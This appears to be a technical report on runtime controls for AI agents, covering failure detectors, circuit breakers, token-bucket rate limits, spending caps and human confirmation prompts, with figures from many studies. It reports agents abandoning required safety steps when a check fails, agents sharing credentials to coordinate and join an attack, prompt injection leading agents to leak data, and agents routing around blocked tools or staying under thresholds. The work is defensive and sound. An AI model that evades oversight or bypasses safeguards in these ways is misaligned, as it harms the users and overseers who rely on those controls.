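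Interventions helped slightly on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks where the agents nearly always failed. A pilot with 50 tasks gave r = 12% and d = 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. One agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a benefit, and in the full test its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. The researchers recommend running such a pilot before deployment. It takes little effort, but an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks, so the estimate of d is very rough.

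A risk score also doesn't show which action would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point, then separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Making the risk scores more accurate as probabilities didn't help tell these cases apart.

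They then trained a controller on the results of the different options. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked, this controller handed over fewer tasks than one based on failure risk (35% against 48%), and more tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly recommends judging an alarm in coding agents by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

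Late alarms are another reason an accurate detector may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop a simulated robot and make it start again. It counted a reset as taking ten times as long as a typical successful attempt. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. By then, stopping saved about 0.09 resets' worth of time, while a false alarm wasted about 1.24. On those figures, acting on alarms saves time overall only if about 93% of them are true. With a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, only about 66% of the monitor's alarms were true, so it wasted more time than it saved. To save time overall, it would have needed a false-alarm rate below 1.01%.

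Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would have been worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. These limits depend on the assumed price of a reset, and in every failure the robot ran out of time rather than breaking something. If an early stop prevented serious damage, L would be much larger and the company could tolerate more false alarms.

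### PROACT-Agent

*PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to find the exact point at which an agent should stop. Before each new call to the agent's model, the guard reads everything that has happened so far and decides whether the agent may continue, so it can catch risks that build up over several steps. Although the paper's full title mentions "circuit-breaking", the guard is a tripwire, because it ends the run and has no rule for resuming.

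To create training data, the researchers cut recorded agent runs into successive stages and had a committee of four language models label each stage safe or unsafe. A fifth model settled disagreements. The researchers discarded everything after the first unsafe stage, because a working guard would have ended the run there. The resulting dataset has 155,780 stages in English and Chinese.

In the strictest test, the researchers trained the guard on two collections of agent runs and tested it on two others. In 90.63% of the unsafe runs, it flagged the first unsafe stage and none of the safe ones before it. Two existing guards did this in 57.99% and 60.42% of the unsafe runs, though they hadn't been retrained on the new data.

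They also used the guard to protect an agent in AgentDojo, where it reduced successful attacks from 2,173 of 10,439 (20.82%) to 42 (0.40%). These figures exclude attacks intended to stop the agent from finishing its work, because a guard that halts the agent can cause the same result. The 7-billion-parameter guard typically took about half a second per check, so it adds little to the age of the agent's signals.

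The guard also halted 7 of 97 clean runs, or 7.2%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 14%. If one run in 1,000 were hijacked, a guard that caught every hijacking and halted 7.2% of clean runs would stop about 72 clean runs for each hijacked one. Such a guard would be worthwhile only if a hijacking does more than 72 times as much harm as a needless halt.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can't undo a tool call that has already returned a result. This matters less in AgentDojo, where the attacker's instructions arrive in a tool's result and the guard can read them before the agent obeys. But if the payment agent mistakenly decides to send $100,000, the guard won't see the transfer until the money has gone. The researchers also haven't systematically studied whether people agree with the models about where a run becomes unsafe. The 90.63% therefore measures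 agreement with other language models, which may make the same mistakes as the guard.

### Matching monitoring to the risk

Monitoring every action closely would be expensive, so companies have to decide which agents need it most. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by authors from companies, universities and civil society, recommends basing this on three factors:

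- *Stakes* are how serious a failure could be. They are high for an agent that handles financial data, and low for one that schedules meetings.
- *Reversibility* is how easily someone can correct a failure. Payments, deleted records and sent messages are hard to take back, while work in a test environment is easy to undo.
- *Affordances* are what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions.

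Autonomy also matters because when an agent acts by itself over several steps, one error can lead to others. The report concentrates on such agents and recommends checks before actions, during them and across steps, since no single check catches everything.

These factors fit the cost formula fairly well. High stakes and irreversible actions increase L, which lowers the threshold for stopping. Greater affordances and autonomy create more ways to fail, which tends to increase p, and can also make failures harder to detect. The report's framework ranks risks but does not specify how many false alarms are acceptable at each level. The report warns that badly calibrated monitoring could overwhelm operators. In the payment example, 1,000 false alarms a day at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of staff time.

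Software can act on much weaker evidence when a protective action is easy to undo. If cancelling a transfer costs the payment company $500 but a temporary hold costs $50, the threshold falls from 0.5% for cancelling to 0.05% for the hold. Closing a customer's account or deleting a suspicious file is harder to undo and should require much stronger evidence.

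## Circuit breakers and rate limits

A threshold determines when software should stop an agent. A circuit breaker also needs rules for how long the stop lasts and what ends it. The usual software version moves between three states:

1. While the breaker is *closed*, actions go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker becomes *open* and blocks every action for a set *cooling period*.
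3. After the cooling period, the breaker is *half-open* and lets one trial action through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and the count returns to zero. If it fails, the breaker opens for another cooling period.

The terms "open" and "closed" come from electricity, where current flows only through a closed circuit. An open breaker therefore blocks actions but, confusingly, a safeguard that "fails open" lets them through.

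The breaker counts only recent failures, such as those in the last 15 minutes, so that a few unrelated failures over several weeks don't trip it. But with a limit of three failures in 15 minutes, one failure every eight minutes would never trip the breaker.

### One full cycle

Suppose the payment company puts a breaker on its agent's restarts. A restart counts as a failure if customers' payments still aren't going through a minute later. Three failures in 15 minutes open the breaker, and the cooling period is ten minutes. Then a faulty release starts using up the servers' memory.

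| Time | What happens | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02–14:09 | The agent restarts the service three times, and payments keep failing | Closed, then open at 14:09 |
| 14:12 | The agent requests a fourth restart and gets a refusal with the reason | Open |
| 14:19 | The agent restarts one server as a trial, and its payments still fail a minute later | Half-open, then open at 14:20 |
| 14:24 | The agent reverts the release, and most servers recover | Open |
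| 14:30 | The agent restarts a server that is still stuck, and it works normally | Half-open, then closed at 14:31 |

The trial involves only one server, so a failed trial interrupts few payments. The breaker covers only restarts, so the agent could still revert the release, which ended the outage. A breaker on all of the agent's actions would have blocked that repair. But a malfunctioning agent could also take any action that a narrow breaker doesn't cover. The company can therefore put a breaker on each tool and add another, with a higher threshold, that covers the whole agent.

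### Who may reset the breaker

Automatic trials after a pause make sense when the fault is in another service, because services often recover without help. If the fault is in the agent, waiting ten minutes changes very little, because the same model resumes with the same instructions and probably the same misleading notes.

A single trial is also a weak test of an agent. If one in every ten accounts the agent blocks belongs to an honest customer, it would still pass one trial 90% of the time. The company would need 29 trials to have a 95% chance of catching the fault, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. Someone would also have to check whether each block was right.

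*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a restart that came before anyone had removed the cause. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. The experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

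When a breaker trips because of the agent's behaviour, a person should find the cause before resetting the breaker. The agent should not have permission to reset it or change its settings.

### What to count besides errors

An agent can do a lot of damage without a single failed call, so its circuit breaker should also track repeated calls, spending, refused actions and attempts to act outside the agent's assigned scope.

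Repetition is the easiest of these to detect. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 failures in which an agent could loop without a dependable limit, found in 47 of the 6,549 agent projects scanned (about 0.7%). In one case, a planner kept asking the model for a plan until the software could read the answer. It had no cap on retries, time or tokens, so the bill would keep growing if the model kept giving malformed answers.

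To catch such loops, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) computes a short fingerprint of each tool call from the tool's name and its inputs. It compares the fingerprints of the 20 most recent calls and detects a stuck loop within three repetitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter formal rule, in which there is a loop if

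hash(actionᵢ) = hash(actionⱼ) for some i < j with j − i ≤ W

W is the window size. A single repeat meets this condition, so an agent that checked a server's health twice after a restart would count as looping. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same call on at least three consecutive turns. That rule allows one extra health check, but it doesn't detect an agent that alternates between two calls forever.

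None of these rules catches an agent that repeats a call with one character changed each time. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) also compares the calls' results and any confirmed changes in the outside world to detect a lack of progress. However, an agent waiting for a long database copy to finish also makes no visible progress. The software could offer it a separate "wait" command with a maximum duration, so that the loop detector can still treat other repetition as suspicious.

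Refused actions are harder to interpret. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), an external "shield" checked a small language model's tool calls and returned refusals so the model could replan. It refused an average of 2.4 calls in episodes with planted instructions and 4.6 in harmless ones. The sample was small, but a breaker that only counted refusals would have tripped more readily on the harmless work. Refusals are still worth counting, and Anthropic's Claude Code stops after repeated ones, but the reason for each refusal matters. A single request from the payment agent for the payroll database may deserve more attention than five badly formatted restart commands.

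### Keeping the breaker outside the model

A model can misread its instructions, invent errors or follow planted text, so it shouldn't keep count of its own calls. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted source of code and checking its output before executing it. *Bounded Autonomy* puts a gateway between the model and everything it uses. Even the calls an agent makes to plan its recovery from an error pass through the gateway and count towards its limits.

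The gateway has to cover every way the agent could produce a blocked effect. If the breaker blocks the "restart service" tool but the agent also has a command line, the agent can restart the service from there. It can do this without any hostile intent, because trying another way after a failure is part of what makes agents useful. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) lists several systems that put checks outside the model, including Progent, which limits an agent's tool permissions for each task, and AgentSpec, which checks each action against rules.

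### The tripwire in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents, and it includes a tripwire that developers can attach to their own checks. When a check fails, the software raises an error and halts the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the toolkit's documentation, describes several kinds of check, which differ in whether they can stop a tool before it acts:

| Check | What it examines | When it can fire |
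|---|---|---|
| Input check, default setting | The user's request | While the agent is working, possibly after a tool has acted |
| Input check, blocking setting | The user's request | Before the model starts |
| Tool check before a call | The tool's inputs | Before that tool acts |
| Tool check after a call | The tool's result | After that tool has acted |
| Output check | The final answer | After all the tools have acted |

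The default input check runs in parallel with the agent to save time. If the check takes three seconds and the agent sends a payment after two, the tripwire fires one second after the payment. The blocking setting prevents this but delays every request, including harmless ones.

The checks also don't cover everything an agent does. Input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the last. Tool checks cover developer-defined functions, but not the toolkit's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer or editing files. Those are among the most powerful tools an agent can have. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

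The SDK's tripwire has no trip count, time window or cooling period. If the application catches the error and restarts the agent, nothing limits how often this happens. A developer who wants a circuit breaker has to record trips outside the run and add a rule for when to resume.

OpenAI also offers a separate library of ready-made checks. According to its *Quickstart*, a check that can't run, for example because someone mistyped a model's name, counts by default as having found nothing wrong. One typo could therefore disable a check on every request without stopping any of them. A strict setting raises an error instead.

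OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe", although it fails open, meaning that actions go through when the safeguard fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same term for the opposite behaviour, in which a compromised breaker disconnects the agent. Because the term is used both ways, anyone buying or configuring a safeguard should ask what happens to the agent's next action if the safeguard crashes.

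### When the agent decides to fail open

An agent may carry on after a check fails, even when the failure produces a clear error. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying databases. The agents had instructions to take a protective step in each task, such as making a backup, scanning a file for sensitive data or checking access rights, but no software outside the agent enforced these steps.

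The researchers did 756 runs of the tasks, some without faults, some with random faults, and some with faults aimed at the protective service. Among the runs that ended normally, the agents dropped the protection after a failure and went ahead in 41 of 249 (16.5%) with targeted faults and 9 of 247 (3.6%) with random faults. The rate was lower with random faults partly because they hit the protective service less often. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so someone who only looked at the result would probably not have noticed that the protection was missing.

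The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped it after a failure, but only because it acted without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs. Even when nothing was broken, the seven models together lost the protection in a third of runs. Several of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

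In a follow-up with four of the models, Ma and colleagues varied how often the service failed and what the agent learned about the failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern. Describing the failure more explicitly didn't reliably help. In 68 runs, agents planned the unprotected action even after a verification tool gave them authentic evidence that the protective step had not succeeded.

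An attacker could exploit this without planting any instructions. Suppose the agent and another application share the file scanner's hourly request quota. If the attacker uses up the quota, the scanner will refuse the agent's file, and the agent may then upload it unscanned. A company should therefore reserve some capacity that only its safeguards can use.

### ARGUS

Ma and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, moves the requirement out of the agent's instructions and into software that controls the action. It works in three steps:

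1. The software keeps a list of conditions for each sensitive action. An upload, for example, needs a successful scan of that exact version of the file. If the scanner fails, the condition remains unmet, and the agent can't remove it.
2. When the agent proposes another route, the software can try the plan on a copy. Copying a file before changing it preserves the original, whereas copying it afterwards doesn't, so only the former plan passes.
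3. Immediately before each action, the software checks the conditions again on the live system.

The researchers tested this with four models in 864 runs. One version of the defence only blocked unsafe actions, and another also told the agent which conditions were missing and how to meet them. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without a defence. None occurred in the 576 runs with one, which the researchers note is the expected result for a correctly built gate. The gate worked on the operations it covered, but an agent with access to a tool the gate did not cover could still get around it.

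While the protective service was failing, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Agents can complete much more work when a service fails closed if they have another safe route and the software identifies it.

A protective condition can also stop being true after it is checked. In 112 scripted tests, the authority for an action expired or changed after the software had approved the plan. The original design allowed all 112 actions, and a version that rechecked the authority just before execution rejected them all.

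The payment company could set different rules for different actions. If the database that counts the agent's actions goes down, the software could block all payments but let the agent restart two servers, with that limit tracked locally. The agent could then still help end the outage, but it couldn't keep restarting servers indefinitely by mistake.

### Token buckets

A rate limit restricts harm before anyone has recognised it. The *token bucket* is a common method, and its tokens are permits, unrelated to the word fragments that language models generate. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per minute. Each action uses one, and when the bucket is empty, further actions have to wait or fail. After m minutes, the software updates the number of tokens as follows:

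new tokens = min(b, old tokens + r × m)

Over any T minutes, the agent can start with at most b tokens and gain at most rT more. Therefore:

actions in time T ≤ b + rT

Suppose a rate limit allows a burst of b = 10 actions plus r = 2 more per minute, and the company takes 15 minutes to detect a malfunctioning agent. Up to 10 + 2 × 15 = 40 harmful actions can get through. If detection took four and a half minutes, as in Microsoft's demonstration, the maximum would be 19.

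The company can also turn the formula around. If it can tolerate N harmful actions, it has to detect the fault within

T ≤ (N − b)/r

For N = 20, that is five minutes. If N is smaller than b, no detection system is fast enough, because the agent can use the whole bucket at once. The company would need a smaller bucket, but b also has to be large enough for legitimate bursts, such as those during a sudden wave of fraud.

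A counter that resets every hour can allow twice its limit within about a minute. With a limit of 20 blocks per clock hour, an agent could block 20 customers at 13:59 and another 20 at 14:00. A token bucket with a capacity of 10 (b = 10) and a refill rate of 2 per minute (r = 2) would allow at most 12 blocks in that minute, although it would allow far more than the hourly counter over a whole day.

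If the software queues actions that exceed the rate limit, they may be out of date by the time they run. At a limit of two actions a minute, an action with 20 others ahead of it waits ten minutes. It is usually safer to refuse the action and have the agent check the situation again, or to recheck the facts behind a queued action just before running it.

### Shared limits

A limit on each agent doesn't limit the group. If 100 agents each have their own bucket, up to 4,000 harmful actions can get through in 15 minutes. This could easily happen if the agents use the same model and all receive the same false signal. The company can add a shared bucket:

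| Limits | One faulty agent | 100 faulty agents |
|---|---|---|
| A separate bucket for each agent (b = 10, r = 2) | 40 | 4,000 |
| One shared bucket of the same size | 40 | 40 |
| Separate buckets plus a shared one (b = 100, r = 20) | 40 | 400 |

A single small bucket gives the lowest total, but it allows each agent an average of one action every 50 minutes, and one busy agent could use up everyone's share. The combination is a reasonable compromise, provided the agents don't normally need more than 20 actions a minute between them.

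Some agents can create other agents, so they could get around a limit that gives each new agent a fresh quota. In the system that Zhan and colleagues built, quotas cover an agent together with the tasks it delegates, and permissions can only become narrower as work passes down, so creating helpers doesn't increase what the group may do.

### Spending caps

A token bucket that counts actions treats a $10 payment and a $100,000 payment the same. A company can instead measure the bucket in dollars, deduct the amount of each payment, and set an overall cap for the day.

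Spending on the model itself needs a separate limit. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* keeps a ledger of all text that enters or leaves the model. Tool calls that don't use the model aren't charged to that ledger, so the gateway limits their number, duration and size separately. A limit on model spending alone wouldn't stop the payment agent from sending $100,000 with a command that costs less than a cent to generate.

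When agents share a budget, the software has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, as with a conditional write. Otherwise, two agents could each spend $800 when only $1,000 remains. If a payment fails, the software has to release the reserved money. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* also stores a record before it sends each call, so a crash partway through still leaves evidence that the call may have gone through.

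Dehghantanha's survey describes "Denial of Cash" attacks, which run up an agent's bills through endless loops or very long outputs. A hard cap prevents an unlimited bill, but an attacker can still stop the agent by using up its budget. Smaller budgets for each customer or job limit the damage. The company should also reserve enough money for an agent to finish or undo a job it has started, because stopping halfway through a repair may leave the service in a worse state.

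### Retries with growing random delays

Retries can turn a short fault into a long one. If the model tries an action three times, its software makes three attempts each time, and a network library makes three attempts for each of those, the failing service receives 27 requests instead of one. It is better if only one layer retries and its retries count towards the rate limit.

The delay between retries should grow and include some randomness. A common rule for retry number n is to wait

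a random time between 0 and min(M, a × 2ⁿ)

where a sets the scale and M is the longest permitted wait. With a = 1 second and M = 60 seconds, the upper limits for the first six retries are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 seconds. Growing delays give the service time to recover. Randomness keeps the agents from returning all at once. If 100 agents lose the same database at the same moment and each retries after exactly ten seconds, the database gets 100 requests together. If they choose random times within a 32-second range, it gets about three a second.

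Retrying for a short time might also have avoided some of the problems in Ma and colleagues' experiments. In their test of ARGUS, only the first three calls to the protective service failed, so a fourth automatic attempt would probably have succeeded. However, six retries under the rule above take about a minute on average, not counting the attempts themselves, so the original signal may be stale by then.

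### Breakers for groups of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes tiered circuit breakers for markets. A small anomaly might raise the price of each transaction or trigger a rate limit on a few unusually fast agents, while a severe one could pause all non-essential agents. The proposed triggers include a surge in transactions, one group taking over an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually quickly.

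Stock exchanges provide the model for circuit breakers. In the United States, trading normally halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. It halts again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to check their information and decide whether the fall makes sense.

Halts can also make panic worse, because traders may rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 with thresholds of 5% and 7%. It ended trading early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it. The market might have fallen anyway, so this doesn't prove that the breaker caused the rush, but the narrow gap between the thresholds probably made the selling worse.

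Agents could respond to a known limit even more precisely than traders do. *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that advanced agents will keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, so it recommends triggers that change and are hidden from the agents. This secrecy would also make it harder for honest operators to avoid false trips.

An exchange also has an advantage over most groups of agents because all the trades it needs to stop pass through its own systems. Agents that communicate through email, shared files and several companies' services have no such central point. A halted share order can wait, but an agent may be halfway through moving a service from one data centre to another when it is stopped. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes a record of every task that agents have delegated, so that overseers can interrupt all the parts of a job. It also proposes a procedure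 for resuming safely.

The paper does not test these breakers, and it says many of its measures still need development. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a small simulation of a related idea with 17 linked agents. When one agent at the top level failed, the software blocked six others that depended on it directly or indirectly. It labelled them by their distance from the original failure so that engineers would know which to examine first. The simulation shows how a block would spread through a known list of dependencies, but not whether the six agents had received anything harmful.

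### Blocking only what a fault has reached

Zhan and colleagues studied the problem in running systems. Their software, Airlock, records which agents have read which outputs. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces where that output went and blocks only the actions it could affect.

In one test, a planning agent gave a home assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry, which spread through the assistant's memory. The assistant could answer questions and switch a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, by which time the assistant had typically sent seven faulty lamp commands.

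| Response to the late alert | Further faulty lamp commands | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the whole team that used it | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the source was useless by then because the assistant had already read the schedule. In a version with an earlier alert, this simple response worked best. It prevented every faulty command and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct, compared with nine under Airlock.

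In the late test, stopping the team did as well as Airlock's default setting, since both halted the assistant and left the automation agent running. Airlock's finer setting withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant could keep answering questions. But about 33 of those answers drew on the faulty schedule, which is acceptable only if a wrong answer does little harm. Across the wider tests, Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than the other methods that let no faulty actions through.

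The tests assume that the alert correctly identifies the faulty output and that agents don't try to evade the software. The first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alert, and an order could take about 2.3 seconds to reach the busiest site, so Airlock had enough time to stop a lamp. A bank transfer that takes effect within a second would be too fast for such an order to stop, so it would need a limit already in place where the money leaves.

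## Confirmation before an action

A company may also want someone to check such a fast bank transfer before it goes through. With a *confirmation*, the software holds the agent's action until a person approves or refuses it. Confirmation helps only if the reviewer has the right information, has time to read it, and answers before the situation changes.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the payment agent wants to block a customer. A prompt that reads "Allow block_account(88213)?" gives the reviewer almost nothing to judge. A useful one might contain the following:

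| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action and target | Block all payments from account 88213, a bakery |
| Evidence and its age | One fraud warning, 6 minutes old; customer record read 20 seconds ago |
| Whether it can be undone | Staff can unblock the account, but the bakery loses sales in the meantime |
| Deadline | The request expires at 14:10 |

The software should take the details in a confirmation request from its own records, because a misled agent will probably describe its action misleadingly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care about whether an action matches their request, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

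A command's name often doesn't reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one of its examples, an agent asks permission to build a program that contains a malicious component. The confirmation prompt shows an ordinary build command, but running it lets the component read the user's secret login key.

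In other cases, the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor a report containing only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. When the agent asks to send it, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

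They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
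| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information. The benefit of organising that information better is less certain, because after adjustment the difference between the last two rows could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

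### Which actions merit a confirmation

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, c the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches, and k the cost of the reviewer's time. A confirmation saves more than that time costs when

p × L × c > k

In the earlier payment example, one action in 10,000 is harmful and costs $100,000, so p × L is $10. If a check takes 30 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, k is $0.50. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions saves $5 per check, but one who catches 5% saves $0.50, which just covers the cost of the check. If the reviewer also refuses 1% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $500, that adds about $5 to the cost of each check, which would cancel out the savings from even the better reviewer.

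It therefore makes sense to reserve confirmations for actions that are likely to be wrong, very damaging or hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends using rules to block forbidden actions and approve low-risk ones, and sending the rest to a person. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, has similar levels. It asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

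The timing of checks also matters in a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. When a mathematical model chose intermediate points for the checks, people finished 13.54% faster than with a single check at the end, because they had less work to redo. This schedule minimises time and assumes that mistakes can be repaired, so an irreversible payment still needs a check before the money moves.

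### Approvals that go stale

An approval is also a signal, and it can become outdated while the request waits or before the action runs. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits. One agent asks to spend another credit and waits for a manager's approval. Meanwhile, a second agent spends the last credit. If the software still treats the manager's approval as valid, the team spends 11 credits.

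*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes making each approval a right to carry out one action once. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The software records the exact action and target, the version of the state the reviewer saw, and an expiry time.
2. The reviewer approves that record.
3. Just before acting, the software checks that the action and state still match, that the approval hasn't expired, and that nobody has used it.
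4. If any check fails, the software refuses the action, and the agent has to ask again.

If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the current state no longer matches the state at approval, so the payment doesn't go through. The last check and the action still need to happen as one indivisible step, as with a version check.

Rechecking conditions after approval prevents harm but can waste the reviewer's work. In one of Peng's tests, a transfer waited for approval while another agent wanted the same budget and 16 unrelated transfers were in progress. When the software rechecked the budget only at the end, the other agent had already spent it, so the approval was useless. Locking the whole system preserved the approval but held up all 16 unrelated transfers. Reserving the money for the pending transfer preserved the approval and let all 16 go through. However,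 the simulated approvals took only about a second, and a manager who takes an hour to approve a transfer would make the reserved money unavailable for that long.

The expiry time should depend on how close the situation is to a point where the approval would be wrong. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate it as

lifetime = distance from the limit / recent rate of change

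and cap it at a maximum. Suppose the payment agent may move traffic to the second data centre only while that centre's load is below 80%. If the load is 70% and has been changing by 2 points a minute, the approval lasts five minutes. At 79%, it lasts 30 seconds.

In five simulated systems, 3.4% to 24.7% of initially correct approvals were no longer correct eight steps later. Among approvals that the rule let through, the figure was 0% to 1.8%. Some of that improvement may come from blocking more actions, including good ones. An exact checker gave the approvals, so the experiment tested their timing but not the judgement of a person or a language model. A sudden jump in load would make the estimate unreliable, which is another reason to recheck the state before acting.

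### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

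Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which an outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and at some point replaced one confirmation prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to argue for replacing most of these prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

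Reviewers did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which tested 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The sessions were short and excessive actions were common, so fatigue had little chance to develop. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

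Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received fewer prompts but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Most of their rules required the software to ask first, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. The study doesn't establish why, and it recruited part of this group later without random assignment. Still, reducing prompts evidently doesn't guarantee that people will judge the remaining ones well.

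Diligent reviewers can also look at the wrong evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each one. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a malicious one. The results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, so they show how more reviewing could reduce safety, but not how much reviewing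 is best for real people.

A company can test its reviewers by planting requests they should refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that approving these requests should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In *auto mode*, a second model called a classifier decides on most of the actions that would otherwise need a prompt. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. As the earlier post describes it, an action passes through up to three stages:

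1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and any narrow exceptions the user has set.
2. The software allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can review those later.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and reasons at length only about actions that this quick check flags.

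The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The longer reasoning cut this to 0.4%, but also let more dangerous actions through:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

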